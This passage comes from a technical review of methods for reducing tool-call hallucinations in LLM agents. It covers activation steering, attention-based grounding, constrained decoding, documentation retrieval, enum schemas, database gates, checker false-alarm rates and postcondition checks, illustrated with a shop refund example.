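In this formula, z lists the activity of the selected neurons, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Before the model writes anything, one detector predicts needless calls and another predicts missing calls. If the needless-call score exceeds its threshold, PRISMS pushes the selected layers towards the average pattern from correct refusals. If only the missing-call score exceeds its threshold, PRISMS pushes them towards the pattern from correct calls. Otherwise it makes no change.

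Across six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, PRISMS reduced the average rate of needless calls from 13.1% to 2.6% and raised the average rate of correct calls on requests that needed a tool from 68.9% to 83.1%. About half of the 14-point rise comes from Gemma-3-4B, which improved from 7.8% to 50.8%, while the other models had less room to improve.

The detectors contributed more to the drop in needless calls than the exact direction of the push did. On Qwen3-4B, PRISMS reduced needless calls from 27.1% to 3.4%, and a random push on the same flagged requests reduced them to 5.6%. When the researchers shuffled which requests received the push, the rate fell only to 24.3%. The right direction mattered more for restoring necessary calls, which reached 91.1% with PRISMS and 80.0% with the random push. The detectors probably had an easier task than they would in a working agent, because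 the researchers left out requests with mixed results.

PRISMS's third detector looks for wrong argument values after the model has written the call. It distinguishes right from wrong values fairly well, but steering did not make the values more accurate. At best, the detector could warn the shop that "A-10482" looks doubtful. To use it, the shop would need access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model through an online service usually lack.

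### What happens when the tools change

Most tests of these methods used tool definitions like those used to develop them. Qi and colleagues tested what happens when the definitions change. They applied five methods (Relign, PALADIN, Gorilla, PRISMS and the steering method of Wu and colleagues, which they call LinSteer) to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B, using only the standard definitions for training or calibration. They then tested the methods on six tool lists, including the standard list, the altered lists from their tests of unmodified models, and two lists with renamed arguments.

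The table gives the average change in the error rate across the five methods and two models, calculated from the published results.

| Tool list | Example of the change | Change in error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | `send_email(recipient, subject, message)` | −8.0 |
| Tool renamed | `send_email` becomes `msg_dispatch` | +4.9 |
| Description reworded | "Send an email" becomes "Push a formatted notification via SMTP" | +2.3 |
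| Arguments renamed | `recipient` becomes `target_addr` | −0.9 |
| Name, description and arguments changed | `notify_relay(target_addr, ...)` | +4.2 |
| Similar tools added | `send_email_template` joins the list | +3.1 |

The error rate counts only wrong tools, except in the rows for the two lists with renamed arguments, where it also counts faulty arguments. For those two lists it is s + (1 − s) × u, where s is the share of requests with a wrong tool and u is the share of the remaining calls with a faulty argument. The conclusions were the same when Qi and colleagues counted only wrong tools throughout.

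Errors fell by 8.0 points on the standard list but rose by a total of 13.5 points over the other five, or about 2.7 points per list. None of the five methods lowered the average error rate over the six lists below that of the unmodified model. Qi and colleagues call it hallucination escape when a method reduces hallucinations with some tool lists but increases them with others, and the average does not fall.

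The averages rose by only 0.2 to 2.0 points, and the increases for PRISMS were too small to distinguish from chance. When a method fixed a request on the standard list, the same request produced a new error on at least one other list roughly 80% of the time.

This matters more to a business that connects its agent to new tools every week than to one whose tools rarely change. The average gives the standard list only one-sixth of the weight, but a business could tune a method on its own three tools and keep their names fixed. On these figures, a typical method would still reduce errors overall if more than about a quarter of requests used familiar definitions and the rest were spread evenly over the other five lists.

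A second experiment kept the tool list fixed and changed the request, using 120 pairs of similar questions that needed different tools, such as questions about Brazil's capital and its largest city. When a method corrected the answer to one question in a pair, it caused a new error on the other about 40% of the time. Every method still reduced total errors, by 9% to 18%. Hallucination escape is therefore more of a problem when tool definitions change than when only the requests vary.

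Qi and colleagues argue that the methods strengthen models' existing habits. All five increased prior strength, which measures those habits, and the methods that increased it most also raised the average error rate most, with a correlation of 0.96. Gorilla increased both the most, even though it was designed to make a model read documentation. Training on familiar definitions apparently taught the models which names to expect, which helps only if the names stay the same.

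That correlation covers only ten combinations of method and model, but another experiment supports the explanation more directly. The researchers split LinSteer's push on Llama-3.1-8B into a part along the model's existing habit and a remainder. The habit part raised the average error rate by 0.9 points. The remainder lowered it by 0.5 points and kept 4.7 points of the original 7.6-point gain on the standard list. At least for this method and model, most of the benefit did not require a stronger habit.

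Training on more varied definitions also helps. Qi and colleagues tested RoTTuning, an older method that trains a model on altered tool and argument names. It lowered the average error rate by more than 5 points on both models, but errors became more common when descriptions were reworded or tools were similar, neither of which the training covered.

None of the five methods changed the rate of faulty arguments by more than 1.5 points on any list. This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that Relign reduced invented argument values more than any other type of hallucination. The tests probably measure different abilities. Relign's test removes necessary details, so an agent can avoid inventing them by asking the user. The requests in the six-list test always have a valid solution, so asking doesn't help.

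### EscapeGuard

Qi and colleagues also propose a remedy, EscapeGuard, which makes the model attend more to the current tool definitions when they conflict with its learned behavior. It works in three steps while the model runs.

First, the harness marks where each tool's name, description and schema appear in the context. Next, a classifier called a conflict probe checks for conflicts between the model's habits and the tool list, and produces a score P between 0 and 1. EscapeGuard adjusts the model's attention only if P exceeds a threshold τ, set at 0.6. Attention controls how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one.

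The model normally gives each earlier piece of text j an attention score zᵢⱼ when it writes piece i, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one. EscapeGuard adds a bonus to the scores of the marked text:

z̃ᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ + λ × (P − τ)/(1 − τ)

The constant λ, set at 1.8, is the largest possible bonus. If P is 0.8, the bonus is 1.8 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.9, which multiplies the weight of the marked text relative to the rest by e^0.9, or about 2.5. If P is 1, the relative weight increases about sixfold. While the model is choosing a tool, the bonus applies to every tool's name and description. Once it has chosen one, a second probe checks for a conflict over arguments, and the bonus moves to that tool's schema.

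If the shop renames `refund_order` to `payment_return`, a method that reinforces the calls a model already tends to make would increase the chance of the outdated name. EscapeGuard steers the model toward whatever name is on the tool list, so it should not need new training each time a tool changes.

The table compares it with RoTTuning on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Tool list | Unmodified model | RoTTuning | EscapeGuard |
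|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.7% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Tool renamed | 50.4% | 35.3% | 8.6% |
| Description reworded | 31.5% | 35.2% | 8.1% |
| Arguments renamed | 46.1% | 36.0% | 29.5% |
| Name, description and arguments changed | 59.6% | 50.7% | 25.4% |
| Similar tools added | 38.0% | 43.1% | 24.3% |
| Average | 41.4% | 35.8% | 17.2% |

The average for Qwen-3.5-9B fell by a similar amount, from 38.7% to 15.6%. EscapeGuard also roughly halved the average for two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. On the paired questions, it cut errors from 103 to 15 for Llama and from 93 to 12 for Qwen. It made the models 4% to 6% slower.

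The same researchers designed the test and the remedy, so these results need independent confirmation. The comparison with the original five methods is also uneven, because those methods used only standard definitions during development, whereas the researchers trained EscapeGuard's probes on examples that included renamed tools and arguments. RoTTuning is a fairer comparison because its training also included altered names, and EscapeGuard still did much better.

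Another experiment raises doubts about how much of EscapeGuard's improvement comes from reading the tool definitions. Across four standard benchmarks and the two main models, EscapeGuard reduced wrong tool choices from about 19% to 8.3%. When the researchers applied the attention bonus to random parts of the context instead, the rate still fell to 14.8%. Some of those random parts may have been tool definitions, but about two-fifths of the improvement evidently did not require targeting them.

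EscapeGuard is less effective when the list contains no suitable tool. In 348 such tasks, where the model should have declined to make a call, Llama's rate of wrong calls fell from 41.3% to 29.6%.

It has even less effect on argument values. For Llama-3.1-8B, undefined argument names fell from 8.7% to 3.5% of calls with the right tool, averaged over four benchmarks, while value errors, counted together with missing arguments and wrong data types, fell only from 7.3% to 6.5%. In a separate test that counted only wrong values, they fell from 12.8% to 12.1%. This is expected because the schema for `refund_order` shows that the call needs an order number but does not contain the customer's order number, so attending more closely to the schema cannot help the model tell whether A-10482 is right.

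Qi and colleagues scored single calls, with at most ten tools on each of the six lists, and they acknowledge that hallucination escape in longer conversations and larger tool collections remains unmeasured. Even the shop's simple refund needs two calls, and the agent must carry the order number correctly from the first to the second. Wu and colleagues give one reason for caution about longer tasks. On 20 simulated airline tasks, they replaced the agent's tool choice whenever the closest tool vector belonged to a different tool. The change in success rate ranged from −30 to +5 points across models, but none of the changes was statistically significant with so few tasks.

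## Grounding calls in tool definitions, documentation and records

Developers can ground a call more directly than EscapeGuard does. They can block schema violations during generation, add documentation for unfamiliar tools, and supply the records that contain the right values.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding limits the choice to tokens that could still lead to a valid call.

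OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the steps. The software first converts the tool's schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules that covers every valid call. After each token, it uses the grammar to work out which tokens could come next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The remaining probabilities then scale up to add to one:

p′(v) = m(v) × p(v) / Σᵤ m(u) × p(u)

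Here p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, and m(v) is 1 if the grammar permits that token and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Suppose the shop's agent has written `{"order_` and gives a probability of 0.6 to `number`, 0.3 to `id` and 0.1 to everything else. Without the grammar, it will probably write `order_number`, which the schema does not define. The grammar permits only `id` here, so the probability of `id` rises to 1 and the agent cannot hallucinate the argument name.

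The grammar constrains the value much less. The schema defines `order_id` as a string, so the grammar allows almost any text, including the invented "A-10482". The invented price also passes, because 59.00 is a number. A developer could add a pattern to the schema, such as a capital A, a hyphen and five digits, but the invented order number would match it too.

On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, a GPT-4o model trained to follow them complied 93% of the time, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%. When it announced these results, OpenAI warned that the values in the output could still be wrong.

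OpenAI and Anthropic both offer constrained decoding for tool calls through a setting called `strict`. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, it guarantees that the model names an available tool and that the arguments follow the schema. For example, a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers receives 2 rather than "two". Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as supporting the feature. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* notes that the company's guarantee doesn't hold when a model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit before it finishes.

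Developers also need to check that strict mode is on. If a request leaves the setting out, OpenAI's newer Responses API uses strict mode only if it can convert the schema to a compatible form. Otherwise, the model still uses the schema, but its calls aren't guaranteed to match it. The older Chat Completions API leaves strict mode off by default.

OpenAI's strict mode requires the schema to mark every argument as required, so the model must write something for each one. A developer can make an argument optional in practice by allowing the value null, which means "no value". If the shop allows null for `order_id`, an agent without an order number can write null, and the harness can then ask the customer for the number.

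The guarantee about tool names matters more for some models than for others. *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn* reports 14 invented tool names in 973 trials with Qwen3 models and none with Anthropic's models.

A grammar also permits any tool on the list, even one that doesn't suit the task, so it could hide a mistake that would otherwise cause an error. For example, an unconstrained model might call the nonexistent `reverse_payment` and get an error that the agent can correct. The grammar would force the model to choose a name that exists, and if it chose `cancel_order`, the call might run without an error.

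### Retrieving documentation

A model can read a tool's definition only if the definition is in its context. With three tools, the harness can include every definition. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends that each description explain when to use the tool, what it returns and what its arguments mean.

When an agent has hundreds of tools, the harness has to select which ones to show the model. OpenAI suggests starting each turn with fewer than 20 and leaving the rest to tool search, in which the model searches the full collection and loads the definitions it needs. This search can fail too. If it misses `refund_order`, the agent is left without a relevant tool, and models in Yin and colleagues' distractor test often hallucinated when their only tool was irrelevant.

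*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) measures how much retrieved documentation helps and how much retrieving the wrong page hurts. Its benchmark, CloudAPIBench, consists of 622 short Python programs that stop just before a call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service, and the model has to write the call. A call is valid if it uses the right function, includes every required argument and adds no undefined ones. The test ignores the arguments' values, so an invented order number would pass here too.

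The researchers classed functions as common if they appear more than 100 times in a large public collection of code, and as rare if they appear at most 10 times. Without documentation, GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 93.7% of the common functions but only 38.6% of the rare ones.

For retrieval, the model first drafts a call. A keyword search uses the draft to find documentation for similar functions, and the software adds the result to the prompt before the model writes the call again. The researchers set the search to return the right function's documentation only half the time. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid.

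| Documentation | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always retrieved | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Retrieved when the draft looked doubtful | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

Constant retrieval helped with rare functions, but it lowered the rate of valid calls by 39 points on common ones, which GPT-4o usually called correctly without retrieval. The model seems to have followed the wrong pages closely. If the right page left its 93.7% rate of valid calls unchanged, it must have written a valid call only about 16% of the time after reading a wrong one. The prompt's instruction to use the retrieved information as a reference probably made this worse.

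A search that fails half the time is a harsh test, and a more accurate one would do less harm. With StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, documentation hurt performance on common functions unless the search found the right page more than 80% of the time. Documentation improved performance on rare functions even when the search was poor.

The researchers also varied the documentation's contents, this time always drawing it from the right page. StarCoder2-3B wrote 41.8% of calls correctly without documentation, 53.2% with a description of the function, and 86.8% with the function's name and a list of its arguments. The full page gave 88.8% but was thirteen times as long as the list. For the shop, this suggests that an up-to-date argument list for `refund_order` would help more than a paragraph about the refund process, at least with the form of the call.

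### When to retrieve and what to keep

The last row of the table comes from a method that retrieves documentation only when it has a reason to. One trigger is an index lookup, which searches a list of all known functions for the name in the draft. If the name is missing, the model has made it up and needs documentation. The other trigger is low confidence:

c = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the function's name. If a model wrote `refund` with a probability of 0.95 and `_order` with 0.62, its confidence c would be 0.62. Jain and colleagues retrieve documentation when c is below 0.8. They use the lowest probability because it is more sensitive to slight uncertainty than an average is. They leave out the arguments because tokens there may have low probabilities when several values are acceptable.

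With both triggers, GPT-4o retrieved documentation for 3.4% of common functions and 50.6% of rare ones. Its share of valid calls over all tasks was 8.2 percentage points higher than without documentation, and the four other models gained 6.9 to 16.4 points.

The index lookup alone helped less than constant retrieval. It raised StarCoder2-3B's result on rare functions from 11.6% to 36.0%, while constant retrieval raised it to 46.1%. The lookup missed cases where the model named a real but wrong function or misused the right one. In the shop example, it would stop `reverse_payment`, which doesn't exist, but accept `cancel_order`, which is a real tool but the wrong one.

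The triggers determine only whether to search. A relevance check then compares each retrieved document with the request and discards those that do not match.

Jain and colleagues did not test such a check, but we can roughly estimate its value from their figures. StarCoder2-3B averaged 54.5% when the search was right about half the time and 87.1% when it was always right. A perfect check would discard every wrong page, leaving the model at about 41.8% on those tasks and raising the average to around 64%. Reaching 87.1% would require a better search, because a check cannot find the right page after rejecting a wrong one.

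A real check would make mistakes. Deciding whether a page of documentation suits a request usually takes another model or a similarity score, and if the check discards the right page, the model has to guess at a rare function again. Customer records are easier to check, because if each order includes a customer number, a line of ordinary code can discard any order that belongs to another customer.

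This study tested models from 2024. Newer ones have probably learned many more functions, so the percentages are out of date. But distracting definitions are still a problem, since even the recent models that Qi and colleagues tested made more errors when the list also included similar-looking tools.

### Supplying the permitted values

An agent can learn from documentation that a refund needs an order number, but it has to get the number itself from a record. The agent in *The Semantic Training Gap* that reported excellent quality at a bonding station also lacked an identifier it needed. It searched for "BOND-1", but the factory's code for the station was S4. The station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

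That failure occurred during development. The controlled test that followed used Qwen3-32B and simulated data from six businesses, including an aerospace factory, a drug manufacturer and a warehouse. The model received 72 ordinary questions, 12 per business, such as "What are the top failure modes at the bonding station?" It answered each one under two conditions. In the first, tools accepted any text as an identifier. In the second, identifiers were enumerated arguments (enums), so the schema listed every permitted value. For example, it listed the aerospace factory's stations as S1 to S6 and included information about each.

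With free text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (the 43% reported earlier). The rate was between 33% and 50% in every business. The invented identifiers sounded right for the industry, such as "TABLET-PRESS-1" for a machine that compresses pills. With enums, the model invented none, and all 72 calls returned the correct result.

The zero was guaranteed because only values from the list were allowed. The 72 correct results are more informative, because the model could still have chosen the wrong station. But it had few to choose from, since five of the businesses had six stations each and the other had 14.

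The permitted values come from a configuration file of 700 to 770 lines for each business, which lists its stations, products, suppliers and defect codes. The software handles each call in three steps:

1. It looks up the identifier in the file. If there is no match, it refuses the call and returns the valid options, so an agent that wrote "BOND-1" can try again with S4.
2. It uses the station's entry to build the database query, for example by selecting the defect codes that apply there.
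3. It attaches the entry and the file's version to the result, so that anyone can see which definitions produced it.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for what happened to the invented identifiers. Its results table lists 31 invented identifiers, 27 empty results and 14 correct results, which add up to 72. The text counts the 27 empty results among the 31 invented identifiers and says the other four caused database errors, which leaves 27 of the 72 calls unexplained. The 43% figure is the same either way, but it is uncertain what share of the invented identifiers returned an empty result rather than an error.

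The study's design also makes it hard to tell why enums worked. The enums both listed the existing identifiers and forced the model to use one of them. In the free-text condition, the model had neither the list nor the constraint, so it mostly had to guess that the bonding station was called S4. The paper acknowledges that plain enums, without the extra information about each station, would probably remove most of the invented identifiers. The study did not test plain enums separately, or test putting the list in the prompt without enforcing it.

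### Supplying a list and enforcing a format

Menxhiqi and Marinova (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, come closer to separating information from format, although in a different kind of task. They studied a website that recommends engineering software. The "tools" are products for people to use, such as circuit simulators, and the model never calls them. The researchers counted any name outside the site's inventory of 82 products as a hallucination, even if the product exists.

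They sent 6,912 requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using up to three safeguards. The first added the site's records about relevant products to the prompt. The second listed the 82 names and told the model to recommend nothing else. The third told the model to answer in JSON, with required fields for each product's name and identifier. Because all three relied on the prompt, the model could still break the rules. Constrained decoding would have prevented this.

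The table shows the share of recommended products that were not in the inventory, averaged over one standard model from each company. The older models are GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the newer ones are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Safeguards | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Product records | 22.1% | 19.1% |
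| List of names | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| JSON format | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Records and list | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Records, list and JSON format | 6.8% | 7.5% |

Including versions with reasoning switched on, the rates ranged from 59% to 74% with no safeguards and from 3.3% to 14.9% with all three. Reasoning did not significantly lower them. The list of names accounted for most of the reduction, and for the newer models, adding the other two safeguards lowered the rates almost no further. The product records also included all 82 names, so the explicit instruction probably explains much of the list's advantage.

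Enforcing only the format worsened results for all six models. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 60.3% to 85.4%. Menxhiqi and Marinova suggest that the required fields lead the model to write a name even when it has no suitable one, so it uses names from its training. They propose testing this by allowing null in those fields, but they did not run that test.

Part of the rise may come from better counting, because the researchers' software found names more reliably in JSON fields than in free text. In a validation sample of 50 responses, it missed 27 names in the 25 free-text responses and one in the 25 JSON responses. That difference is probably too small to explain GPT-5.2's 25-point increase. The software also counted labels such as "Practical Tips" when a model put them in a name field. Such generic labels made up 18% of the out-of-inventory mentions that the researchers classified.

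Another 59% of those mentions were real products, such as Altium Designer, and 23% were close but inexact matches for names in the inventory. None of the 197 most frequent names was a made-up product. The study therefore measures how well models keep to a list more than how often they invent products. An agent needs the same ability, because it can't call a tool the shop lacks, even if the tool is real.

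Even with all three safeguards, about half of the responses contained at least one name not in the inventory. But the models typically recommended 7 to 19 products at a time, whereas a tool call names only one tool.

The JSON result is a reason for the shop to be careful with strict mode. A required `order_id` is also a field the model must fill, and if the context contains no order number, the model may make up a plausible one. The study did not test tool calls or constrained decoding, so the size of any such effect is unknown. The model could avoid guessing by calling `find_orders` first, or by returning null if the schema permits it.

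### Applying this to the refund

The shop can choose how much of the order number to leave to the model. The table shows four designs, assuming that strict mode is on.

| How the tool defines the order | Can the agent name A-10482 without a lookup? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any text | Yes | The agent invents any value |
| Text that fits a pattern | Yes | The agent invents a value in the right format |
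| A list of this customer's orders | Only if A-10482 is on the list | The agent picks the wrong order from the list |
| No argument, because the program supplies the order | No | The program supplies the wrong order, or the customer did not want a refund |

OpenAI recommends the last design when the application already knows the order, and gives a refund as an example. If the customer has selected an order from a menu, the tool becomes `submit_refund()` with no arguments, and ordinary code passes the order number. That code could also set the refund amount from the price in the order. The model then only decides whether to request the refund and has no values to invent.

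This works less well when the customer types "refund my last order" without selecting an order. A program can pick the most recent order by date, but the customer may mean the last parcel to arrive. With a list of recent orders, the agent could use the rest of the conversation to choose one, or ask the customer.

If the customer places a new order after the harness has built the list, strict mode prevents the agent from naming that order and may push the agent towards an older one. The shop can reduce this risk by rebuilding the list just before each refund. The factory system's definitions can also go out of date, because it keeps the same version of the configuration file throughout a conversation so that every call uses the same definitions.

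Rebuilding schemas frequently has drawbacks. OpenAI warns that changing schemas between requests may slow down its fine-tuned models. Anthropic stores processed schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, with weaker protection than it gives to messages. It tells customers to keep protected health information out of schemas, including enums, so a pharmacy could not safely build an enum from a patient's prescriptions.

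Someone also has to make sure the records are right. According to *The Semantic Training Gap*, a configuration file takes four to eight hours to write once the author has the necessary information, but in an older factory, finding out what the existing identifiers mean can be the harder job. Two plants may also use the same station code for different equipment, so an agent could choose a permitted value and still query the wrong machine. In *Semantic Grounding as a Hallucination Mitigation Layer for Reliable AI Agents*, Tuteja, Bisht and Bedi propose using small language models to connect a company's database definitions to their meanings, with a person checking the uncertain cases.

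Long lists make retrieval a problem again. The 82 product names fitted in a prompt, but a shop with 50,000 products would have to search for a few candidates first, and the model could choose only from those. The factory study claims that models choose just as accurately from larger enums, but it never tested a list of more than 14 stations.

Some values are not in any record. If the customer writes that one of the two mugs in the order arrived broken, the right refund depends on the price of a mug, the shop's policy and perhaps the delivery fee. A program can cap the refund at the $59 the customer paid, but $20, $29.50 and $35 would all pass. The harness has to compare the proposed amount with the conversation and the shop's policy after the model has written the call to tell whether it is justified.

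## Checking calls with ordinary code, before and after they run

Before the harness sends a proposed refund to the payment system, it can check the call with ordinary code. These checks take almost no compute, give the same answer every time and don't need a second model that might also hallucinate. After the call, similar code can check whether the refund went through and whether the agent's message to the customer is true.

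### Four checks on a refund

Each check in the table rules out some wrong calls that pass the one above it.

| Check | What the code consults | A wrong call that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The tool exists and the arguments fit | The schema | A refund of an invented order number |
| The order exists | The order records | A refund of a stranger's order |
| The order belongs to this customer | The customer's login and the order records | A refund of the customer's older order |
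| The shop's rules allow the refund | The order's status, price and earlier refunds | A refund of an eligible order that the customer didn't mean |

Constrained decoding already enforces the schema, but the other checks need the shop's records. Suppose an order number is "A-" followed by five digits, and 10,000 of the 100,000 possible numbers belong to real orders. A randomly invented number would then pass the existence check 10% of the time, nearly always by matching another customer's order. The shop could make this check much stronger by using long random order numbers, because an invented number would almost never match a real one.

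A better test is whether the order belongs to the customer. If the customer has placed four orders, a random order number will match one of them only 4 times in 100,000. The customer's identity has to come from the login, since a model could also invent a customer number. But agents don't invent numbers at random, and one might reuse an older order's number from earlier in the conversation, which would pass the check.

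In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested what happens when a wrong value gets past the schema. The experiment replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong value of the right type, such as another patient's number, and compared each run with an unaltered run of the same task. Where the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Xiong and colleagues found that altered values lowered success by only about 12 points. Gurram's scoring probably explains part of the gap, because it fails a run unless the agent later repeats the call with the right value. The seven models are old, but a schema would accept the same values from a newer model.

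### Gates that read the database

A gate is a rule that determines whether the harness runs a proposed call, refuses it or passes it to a person. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on the airline tasks in tau2-bench. The airline's written policy forbids some cancellations, but the tool `cancel_reservation` checks only that the reservation exists. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool returned an error.

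The researchers wrote four gates, each with this form:

g(tool, arguments, database) → allow or reject

A gate reads the database but never changes it. If the gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason instead of a result and can try something else. One gate checks whether the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken allow a cancellation. The others check baggage changes, block changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before changing it.

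With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. A gate can stop a wrong action without leading the agent to the right one. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two-thirds of those runs still failed.

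The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it rejected a call, but another gate was right only 5% of the time. A shop should therefore test each rule separately, for example on past refunds. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a way to turn written policies into gates. It tests each rule by replaying old runs that succeeded and counting how many of their calls the rule would have refused.

The *NOMOS* gates raised success on single airline runs from 39.2% to 47.6%. The gain was statistically significant only on measures that required success in two, three or four repeated runs. Neither study found much benefit in retail, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to retail tools already enforcing their own conditions. This suggests that a shop should build its rules into `refund_order` where it can, so they apply to every program that calls the tool.

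Many rules depend on information outside the call. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that code cannot check 29 of them from the arguments alone, because they depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup. Code handles lookups well. For example, the retail rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) track each order's original payment method from one call to the next, and a shop could use such a rule to keep a refund from going to a different card. Some of the airline rules depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, which is harder for ordinary code to extract reliably.

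Someone also has to write the rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses 45 rules for 43 customer-service tools. Its developers drafted the rules automatically and then corrected them by hand. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the agent's own model wrote 16 rules from the airline policy in a single attempt. Those rules gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests and blocked none of the 49 correct changes in the benchmark's solutions. These results are encouraging, but a mistake in a rule affects every call the rule covers.

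### False alarms and base rates

Refusing a correct call also does harm. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured this harm for shell commands, which consist of a program's name followed by options and the files or text to work on. The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 command-line tools. A fifth are valid commands from a collection that people maintain. The rest contain a deliberate error: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, or a long or short option that the program lacks.

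The checker tests the syntax with the shell's parser, confirms that the program is installed, and compares the options with the program's help text. Together, these checks catch 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flag 10.0% of valid ones.

The syntax and program checks catch half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Both results are partly due to the test's design, because half of the deliberate errors were missing programs or broken syntax, and Althoubi confirmed those errors with the same two utilities the checker uses.

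All 198 false alarms came from the option check. The checker extracts a list of options from each program's help text, and the list is sometimes incomplete. For example, `grep --colour` is valid, but the checker would flag it if it had found only `--color`. The syntax check avoids this problem because it uses the same parser that would run the command.

The number of false alarms a developer sees depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Let b be the share of commands that are invalid, r the share of invalid commands that the checker catches, and f the share of valid commands that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is then:

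r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands are invalid, the checker flags about 48 of them along with 95 of the 950 valid ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false.

| Invalid commands per 1,000 | Caught | Valid commands flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (as in the benchmark) | 766 | 20 | 97% |
| 50 | 48 | 95 | 34% |
| 10 | 10 | 99 | 9% |

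The checker is equally accurate in every row, but its warnings become less reliable as the agent improves. A developer who tests it mostly on bad commands will greatly overestimate how reliable its warnings are.

Althoubi cut false alarms to 7.0% by ignoring options with one dash and several letters, such as `-name`, because help texts often leave their status unclear. The checker still caught 95.8% of invalid commands, but only because none of the deliberate errors involved such an option.

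A more broadly useful idea in the paper is to let the exact checks block a command and have the option check only warn the agent. If 50 of 1,000 commands were invalid, with the benchmark's mix of errors, the harness would block 25 commands, all of them invalid. The shop's checks divide similarly. The harness can determine from the database whether an order belongs to the customer, so it can refuse a call that fails this check. A rule that flags unusually large refunds is closer to the option check, so it should send the call to a person instead of blocking it.

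The errors in this benchmark are artificial. Althoubi tested only 42 commands from a real model, all of them valid, so the 95.8% may not hold for the mistakes that agents actually make.

### Calls that carry their own evidence

The same study tested file edits, where the format of the call largely determines whether a mistake raises an error. A coding agent reads a file, then sends an edit to a tool that applies it. If someone adds a line at the top of the file between those two steps, all the code below moves down one line.

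Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and specified the correct result of each in advance. Althoubi then shifted or re-indented the code before applying the edits.

| How the edit identifies the code to change | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly, with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
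| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

When code shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files. The tool could not detect the shift because lines 40 to 52 still existed but contained different code. Edits by function name went wrong 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files had two functions with the same name.

Exact quotation often fails, but when the tool finds no match it returns an error, so the agent can reread the file and send a new edit. Accepting the closest match avoids most of those retries but causes some silent errors, which rose to 39.3% when an edit changed several places at once. The tool also has to return an error when a quotation matches more than one place. When Althoubi let it use the first match instead, exact quotation produced silent errors in 2.0% of cases.

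An order number has the same weakness as a line number. It points to a record but carries nothing the tool could compare with the record's contents. If `refund_order` also required the product and the order date, the program could refuse any call whose details didn't match. An agent that invented "A-10482" would then also have to guess a matching product and date. The check wouldn't catch an agent that looked up the wrong order and copied all its details. Althoubi recommends designing tools around content that code can check, but tested the idea only on commands and edits.

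### Confirming that a call took effect

A correct refund call can still go wrong after the harness sends it. If the payment system processes the refund but its reply gets lost, the agent gets a timeout error. If the agent then tries again, the customer may be refunded twice, for a total of $118.

A postcondition is a statement that should be true of the records if the call worked. For the refund, it could be:

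C = [a refund exists for A-10482] and [its amount is $59.00] and [there is only one]

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) let this check return one of three values, because records don't always update at once. The table applies their approach to the refund.

| Postcondition | What the records show | What the harness should do |
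|---|---|---|
| True | One refund of $59.00 for the order | Report success |
| False | No refund, and none in progress | Send the request again |
| Unknown | The records are out of date or unavailable | Wait and check again |

When the harness repeats a request, it sends the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment system recognise the repeat and ignore it if the original went through.

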